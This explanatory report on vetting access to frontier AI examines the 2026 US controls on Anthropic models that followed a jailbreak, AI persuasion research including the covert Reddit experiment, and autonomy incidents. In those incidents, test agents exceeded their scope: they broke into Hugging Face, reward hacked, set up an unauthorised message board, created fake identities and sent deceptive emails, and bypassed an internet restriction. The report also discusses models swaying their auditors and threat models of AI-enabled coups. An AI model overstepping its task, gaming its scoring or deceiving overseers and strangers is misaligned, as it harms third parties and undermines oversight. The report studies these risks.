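Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said he gave no specifics. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarised two more reasons from press reports: a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

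The warning concerned a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards through prompting. Amazon's researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

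Anthropic had an interest in that result, but many outside specialists agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models also pose. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. Stamos works for an AI security company, which may want access to such models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), he said that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models.

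Stamos also said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel for flaws on request, and that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. His criticism is therefore strong for Fable 5 and much weaker for Mythos 5. Amazon's jailbreak is still no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because that model's users were vetted and already had fewer safeguards. The case against Mythos 5 has to rest on the risk that it would reach a foreign intelligence service, and the government has published no evidence of that risk.

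According to Fortune (2026), the administration held that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities and was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument about other models. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Officials had some reason to take the jailbreak seriously. Anthropic itself says that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a broad one eventually, so a narrow one might be an early warning of that. A source told Axios that officials intervened on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests support that description, since GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at building exploits on ExploitBench.

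It is harder to explain why officials acted after the release of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The improvement was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

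### Nationality, vetting and government approval

In less than three weeks, three different tests decided who could use these models.

| Test | Attackers it excludes | Attackers it misses | Legitimate users it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Foreigners who use their own identity | Americans who intend harm, and foreigners with an American's account | Allied governments, foreign companies, foreign staff of US companies |
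| Developer's vetting | Applicants with no record or with weak security | Insiders, and front companies with convincing papers | Small organisations and independent researchers |
| Government approval | People and front companies known to intelligence services | Insiders, and misuse by the government itself | Anyone officials have not yet considered or do not favour |

Nationality is a poor guide to intentions, and honest people are more likely than attackers to obey the rule. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of would-be attackers and 60% of honest users are foreign, and that half of the foreign attackers can borrow or steal an American's account. The rule then stops 35% of the attackers and 60% of the honest users. It also would not have stopped the American scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

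The rule is also hard to apply inside a company. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a firm might break the rule without anyone logging in to Claude, for example if a foreign employee used an internal program that automatically sent requests to Fable 5.

Lutnick partly abandoned the nationality test on 26 June, when his second letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved partners. In effect, he accepted that approving an employer was enough, and that checking its employees' nationality added little.

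He also allowed the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, to return first. This is consistent with vetted access, because the safety of Mythos 5 depends mainly on who uses it, and officials could approve a short list of users. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safety depended on safeguards that officials doubted.

A government can check names against secret intelligence, which may reveal something Anthropic cannot easily discover, such as that a seemingly respectable supplier works for a foreign spy agency. This is a good reason for joint review, which Anthropic now uses for its Specialized Access tier. Anthropic knows more than the government about what its model can do and which defenders would benefit, but it also earns money from each customer it admits.

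In June, government approval was by far the narrowest of the three. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos models through Glasswing. The approval of 26 June covered only some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including its international partners. Such a short list leaves most defenders without the model. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government approval process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and should not become "the long-term default". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

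### The missing criteria

Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House published the criteria for getting on either list. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who in the administration decides whether to restore access, by what criteria, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

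Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. Such a scale could help a government decide when to withdraw a public model, but not which organisations deserve access to Mythos 5. An independent body would have to do the scoring, because developers have a reason to score their own models leniently.

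### Concentration of power

Restricting a powerful model to a small trusted group gives its members a capability that others lack, and the people who choose the members may want to misuse it themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that advanced AI could do much of their work instead. The paper warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a particular leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to powerful capabilities, including cyberattack and military planning.

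Vetted access is most directly relevant to exclusive access. The models of June 2026 could not have carried out a coup, and the approvals lasted only days or weeks. But a government with sole control of a model like Mythos 5 could use it to break into the phones of opponents or journalists, and vetting users would not prevent this if the government did the vetting. The power to approve users also benefits officials who never use the model, because a company that needs access has a reason not to criticise them.

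The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The company had asked the Defense Department to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Anthropic sued and won only in part, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A court permanently struck down one important designation, partly because it was unconstitutional, but a second survived on appeal and still lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. No public evidence shows that the June directive was retaliation, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about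 the capability itself. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

Several measures would reduce this danger. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant point to an approved competitor with weaker credentials. They would also show forgers which credentials to fake, but Anthropic publishes detailed criteria for its cyber tiers and seems to accept that risk. Applicants could also appeal to someone outside the department, who would check whether officials followed the criteria. The appeal would have to be fast, because the June controls lasted 18 days and few courts decide a case in that time. An outside auditor with access to usage records could check what approved users, including government agencies, do with the model.

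These measures depend on officials obeying the rules, and the coup scenario assumes that some will not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Each additional user slightly raises the risk of ordinary misuse, but that seems acceptable if the new users can watch the others, as a legislature, a court or a rival company might. Adding twenty more contractors who work for the same ministry would bring the same risk but little oversight. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 end exclusive access altogether, but they give criminals access too.

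### Governments that depend on US decisions

The nationality test treated allies and adversaries alike. Within three days, US allies were speeding up plans for their own AI, according to Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026). The columnist Ross Douthat wrote in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) that the directive had started a new kind of conflict. If whole economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, the US government will be able to switch those models off.

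The controls ended on 30 June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote on 5 July that Washington still decided which allies could use the models most capable in cybersecurity, and that the dispute would be discussed only informally at the alliance's Ankara meeting. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on its allies and should improve funding for its own technology companies. A country with its own models would not need American approval to use them, but they would protect it less well if they were much weaker than those its attackers used.

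Britain faced the problem again in late September, when the White House asked American developers to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to new models, arguing that the United States should test American systems first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays reports by The Telegraph and Politico. By 12 October the institute was again due to receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release.

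The institute is one of the few bodies outside the US government with the skill and access to test these models, so the September request would have removed an independent tester as well as a foreign user. Britain lobbied successfully to get its access back, but a smaller country without such an institute would find that harder.

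## Persuasion: why checking the user does not protect the audience

Approving a model's users means judging the people who operate it, whether a company or a government does the approving, but with persuasion the people at risk are those who read what the model writes. For four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, academic researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, without telling its members, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The experiment came to light in April 2025. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the forum has 3.8 million members. A member posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

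The researchers used dozens of accounts. In some comments, the AI model posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A second model read each poster's earlier comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first could tailor its reply. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the second model's instructions included the false claim that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless before posting it.

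The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. An unpublished draft claimed that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of humans, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. That claim is weak evidence because people on this forum have asked to be challenged, a delta does not show whether the new opinion lasted, and the model could invent personal experiences that an honest commenter would not have.

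### What the ethics review had said

A researcher then employed at the University of Zurich had submitted the plan to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024. According to Ho (2025), the study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers told nobody on the forum about the experiment until it was over. They also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

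The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and would not block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers first argued that the study was important enough to justify breaking the rules, then apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

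In April 2024 the lead researcher had a university post and a project meant to make political debate less hostile, and would have passed almost any check on identity and affiliation. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the researcher left in September and began the experiment only afterwards. A developer that rechecked the researcher's employment after that would have found that it had ended, but would not have learned about the plan to deceive people. Asking for the ethics committee's opinion would have been more useful, because the committee had identified the problem. But that means checking the proposed use, and few developers could do that for every customer who writes for the public.

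### How persuasive the models are

Controlled trials measure persuasion better than deltas do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

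The persuasion came mostly from facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so the profiling on Reddit may have contributed little. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In fact-checking, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78% when it had other instructions.

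A second set of trials compared models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or a model. The table shows how far political opinions shifted compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

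| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further the models shifted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

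The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average.

The models' advantage came largely from writing more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

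In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

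Outside a paid survey, people may also not stay in a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

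That is good evidence against the fear that a slanted assistant will slowly convert its users, at least on one policy over two months. It is less reassuring about operators who seek out an audience, as the researchers on Reddit did among people who had asked for arguments. Small effects can also add up. Suppose ten million people use a slanted chatbot and it moves 1% of them, which is 100,000 people. A campaign that persuades 1% of the same ten million to have an open conversation, and moves 21% of those, gains 21,000. If the effect then faded as it did in the 2026 trials, about 3,000 would remain after some months. A campaign that held its conversations in the week before an election would lose much less of its effect by the vote.

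*AI chatbots can influence voters* (AFP, in Vanguard, 2025) describes other experiments, in which people talked to a chatbot that supported one side. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and about one in 25 in the United States changed how they said they would vote, although they all knew they were talking to an AI. David Rand, a senior author on the research, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

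### What a small open-weight model can do

Vetting users helps most when the restricted model is far ahead of models anyone can download. In persuasion, that lead appears to be small. In the 2025 trials, the estimated gain from training a model with ten times as much computing power as the largest then available was only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer's training choices can matter more than size.

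The researchers also tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. At each turn, the model generated at least 12 replies, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training it to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build persuasive systems, bypassing the safeguards on commercial ones.

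That conclusion needs a qualification, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 earlier conversations. OpenAI could have refused a customer who wanted to do this. Someone avoiding OpenAI would need another model to do the choosing, but open-weight models have improved enough since then that this is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A large set of conversations with measured changes of opinion may be harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 trials, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. Restricting access to such data may reduce this risk more than restricting access to the model.

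### Lawful clients and large audiences

Vetting helps in cybersecurity because a tester and a criminal send the same request for different reasons. Persuasion lacks that clear division, since a political campaign, an advertiser or a government ministry has a registered address, a lawful purpose and a strong motive to change minds at scale. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. They expect the richest organisations to gain most if they have the best access to persuasive models, but add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete. A vetting scheme that favoured established organisations would increase the advantage of the richest and reduce the benefit to smaller groups.

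A developer can ban political use in its contract and close the account of any campaign that breaks the ban. This should work reasonably well against large organisations with a reputation to protect. But a ban on political use does not cover commercial persuasion, and the border between political and other uses is hard to draw. The Zurich project, for example, described itself as research on reducing polarisation. Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that training a model to refuse political requests leaves its ability to persuade intact, because a model that can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal could also persuade them to drink Coca-Cola. A contract is also a weak restraint on a government that can withdraw the developer's permission to sell, as the US orders of June 2026 showed.

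Keeping the number of customers small also does little to limit the number of people they influence. A hundred thousand conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the 2026 political trials, would take one canvasser about 13 years of full-time work. With enough computing capacity and willing listeners, a single approved customer could run them in an afternoon.

The most obvious way to address this is to monitor logs. A developer that hosts the model can see when an account argues the same case to thousands of strangers, and can read the instructions that tell the model what to argue. Monitoring would probably catch a large campaign that broke the rules, but a developer would have difficulty catching one the size of the Reddit experiment, which posted about 15 comments a day. The experiment's instructions to profile users would have been more revealing than its volume. But those instructions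 also included a false claim of consent, which would have looked like an ordinary research statement unless the developer contacted the university to check it. High volume is also normal for a lawful advertiser, so reviewers need a rule for telling unacceptable persuasion from ordinary marketing, and knowing who the user is does not give them one.

The audience's lack of consent matters only in combination with the user's lawful motive to influence it. The victims of a biological attack never consented either, but vetting can protect them because an honest scientist has no reason to harm them. An honest campaign does have a reason to influence its audience, so checking that the campaign is honest does not protect the audience. Vetting does help against scammers and foreign influence operations, because identity checks make it more expensive for them to open accounts. This benefit shrinks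 as the models they can download improve.

Some protection has to come from the platforms where people read the messages. A social network can limit automated accounts and verify who is posting, much as a DNA supplier can screen an order whichever model designed it. Reddit said it had detected many of the researchers' fake accounts, but the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. Labels that tell readers a message came from an AI look like a weak safeguard, since the 2026 paper cites research in which this disclosure did not make messages less persuasive.

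A model can also influence an audience when its user doesn't want it to. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a test in which models turned people's texts into improved social media posts. The models changed the writers' positions even when instructed to keep the meaning. Different models leaned in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. The researchers also recreated a feature on the social network X that explains posts. The recreated feature was more favourable to posts against abortion than to posts for abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

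In simulations of real social networks, such small changes gradually shifted opinion across whole communities. Simulations are weaker evidence than trials with people, and Kalla's result is a reason to doubt that every small nudge accumulates. But if the effect is real, checking users would not prevent it, because the slant comes from settings chosen by the developer or the platform, and an honest writer with an approved account would spread it unknowingly. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that suppliers could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access.

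### When the trusted user is the one persuaded

Mowshowitz made an exception for very narrow groups of trusted parties who work behind something like an air gap. Without a network connection, a model cannot post comments or message voters by itself, but it can still influence the person using it. That person can then leave the room with a changed opinion or a printed copy of the model's arguments. Only a limit on who reads the output reduces this risk, and the limit has to cover summaries and quotations as well as the original text.

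The chance that a model persuades at least one reader grows with the number of readers, just as the chance of misuse grows with the number of users. Suppose that each reader has a 1% chance of giving in to a harmful request, such as weakening the model's security, and that readers decide independently. The chance that at least one gives in is about 5% with five readers and over 99% with 500, so keeping the list of readers short greatly reduces the risk. But if the model could convince almost anyone, as OpenAI's critical level of 2023 required, the chance for each reader might be 90%, and even one reader would be too great a risk. A short list therefore protects against moderately persuasive models, but not against the ones that worried Mowshowitz most.

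A developer could also require two people to approve any dangerous step. If both read the output and decided independently, a 1% chance of persuading one person would become a 0.01% chance of persuading both, but a 90% chance would fall only to 81%. In practice, two colleagues who read the same argument don't decide independently. The second person gives more protection by judging the proposed action without reading the model's argument for it.

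Judging by these trials, which measured shifts of opinion on policy and gifts of less than a pound, current models are far from the critical level. But the trials do give some reason to take the risk to operators seriously. Among participants in the 2026 trials who at first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The models' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. An engineer deciding whether a system is safe has more at stake than a survey participant and more time to check the system's claims, so these figures do not apply directly to engineers.

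The people with the most influence over a model's release also read its output. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model with harmful aims could sway its auditors, and Mowshowitz feared that a very persuasive model might convince people it was not dangerous. The result on length and speed suggests a partial defence. An auditor who allows only short replies, and has time between them to check each claim, removes the model's main advantage. The models were still about as persuasive as coached champions at that pace, so the risk would be smaller but not gone. Kalla's finding is some evidence against another of Mowshowitz's concerns, that long use could open new weaknesses in the user. But an auditor who asks a model to argue for its own safety is inviting open persuasion, the kind that moved people most.

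### How current rules treat the risk

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so persuasive ability alone no longer triggers the framework's requirements before release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), three other measures cover the risk: the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. All three apply to what the model does or what people use it for, rather than limiting access to trusted users, which suits a risk that often comes from lawful clients. One weakness is that an investigation starts only after somebody has used the model.

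According to the same announcement, OpenAI tracks a capability within the framework only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain there which of these criteria persuasion fails. The trials show that researchers can measure it. OpenAI could argue more plausibly that persuasion fails the last criterion, since opinions change gradually and the measured effects mostly wear off within months. That argument is weaker for elections and for money sent to a fraudster, where a few days of influence can have irreversible results.

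Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a capability level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's Code of Practice also requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model. A company selling a model in Europe may therefore have to assess a risk that its own framework leaves out.

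Assessing the risk does not settle which safeguard to use. Opening access in stages, an option in the code, would give a company time to watch for covert campaigns before more customers arrive, but it would not protect the first approved advertiser's audience. Limits on use would protect audiences better, such as bans on inventing personal experiences and on profiling people without their knowledge, both of which the Reddit experiment would have broken. Neither limit would prevent the slant that the Oxford researchers found in writing tools. The researchers argue that the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, do not directly address that kind of influence.

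## Autonomy: incidents in which the developer was the user

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used "model autonomy" to cover both the risk of people directing adaptable systems to do harm and the risk of models acting without direction. Checking users affects only the first risk.

When people direct the harm, autonomy increases how much each of them can do. A fraud gang that once needed fifty people to write to its victims might need only two people and a few hundred agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Vetting users therefore prevents more harm than it does with an ordinary chatbot, because each criminal it keeps out would have done more damage. The gang can still use an open-weight model if one is good enough.

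The other danger is a model that acts beyond what anyone asked. One way to tell the two dangers apart is to imagine showing the user each action in advance. A criminal would approve a theft he wanted, but an honest engineer would stop it, and no check on the engineer could have predicted the model's attempt. The 2023 framework also treated this danger separately from release, which was the subject of its remark about trusted parties. For models at the critical level, it required "dependable evidence" that the model would not start the most dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. This requirement applies to the model itself, and OpenAI would have to meet it before any customer was involved.

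### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI quarantined the main model's parameters, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened security across its research systems.

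The main model was a research system that OpenAI had never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI ran all of these agents itself, so access was already limited to the most trusted user, the developer itself.

OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, but not to attack Hugging Face. Each test task had an answer to retrieve, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents had set up a message board without permission, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on it during the incident. Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developer did not intend. The sample scorecard in the 2023 framework had already listed reward hacking as something to test for under autonomy.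 Most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

One agent reasoned that it should not attack a real company and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The same research model produced both refusals and attacks in the same series of tests, so a few well-behaved runs reveal little about how often a model stays within its instructions.

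METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. METR concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from the agents' efforts to understand the scoring program, which fits OpenAI's account. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had requested the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The public depends largely on OpenAI's account of those earlier months.

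### Similar cases at Anthropic and among outside testers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The people who set up a misconfigured evaluation are partly at fault, and a model may be unable to detect that a target is real, but neither fact reduces the harm to the target. Vetting users would not have prevented that harm, because the user was the developer.

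The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of 122 runs of one cyber task, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. OpenAI reported another case the same day, from Irregular, a company that tests its models.

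AISI had allowed the agents to attack only a simulated network, but it had also given them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use that access, and AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but few testers would think it necessary to forbid an agent from deceiving strangers. The title of AISI's October analysis, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", suggests that AISI did not attribute the whole incident to unclear instructions.

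A government institute whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour is about as well vetted as a user can be. It tested versions of the models that were not on sale. Its incident resembled OpenAI's because both organisations gave a capable model a hard task, removed some of its safeguards and left it a way to reach the outside world.

According to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The agent was still in training, and no outside tester was involved yet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

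### How often models leave their scope

The table gives the published rates at which models exceeded their instructions in several tests. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.

| Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating in cyber tests, July 2026 | Shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions | 7.8% to 14.1% across five models |
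| AISI, simulated supply-chain attacks, September 2026 | A completed attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% |
| OpenAI, published at Astra's launch | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% |
| OpenAI, test for GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Exploiting a service outside the task | GPT-6 Cyber 0.07%, GPT-5.6-Cyber 5.51% |

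The cheating rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the rates for the simulated attacks come from The Next Web. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the figures from Astra's launch. The last row follows from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Cyber left such services alone in 99.93% of tests, while its predecessor did so in 94.49%.

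Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but far more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to overstep. A stronger model may have a higher rate because fewer of its attempts fail. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so its figures do not apply to the product customers use.

The 0.07% and 29.2% figures come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is 400 times safer than Astra. OpenAI's test measured whether the model exploited a forbidden service within its reach. AISI's simulation allowed a long operation against people outside the task, including several steps that a tester might not have foreseen. OpenAI's result also depended on the test conditions. When OpenAI added its deployment safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the forbidden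 service in every run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

Comparisons between models on the same test are more useful, and on one such test GPT-6 Cyber improved nearly eightyfold on its predecessor. However, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had trained the model on a simulation of one of the summer's incidents. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned to avoid that kind of mistake, but weaker evidence about whether it would misbehave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also remains concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

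Newer models have not improved steadily either. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. A developer therefore has to measure this tendency in each new model, preferably with outside testers who design their own scenarios to tempt the model to overstep.

### Danger before release

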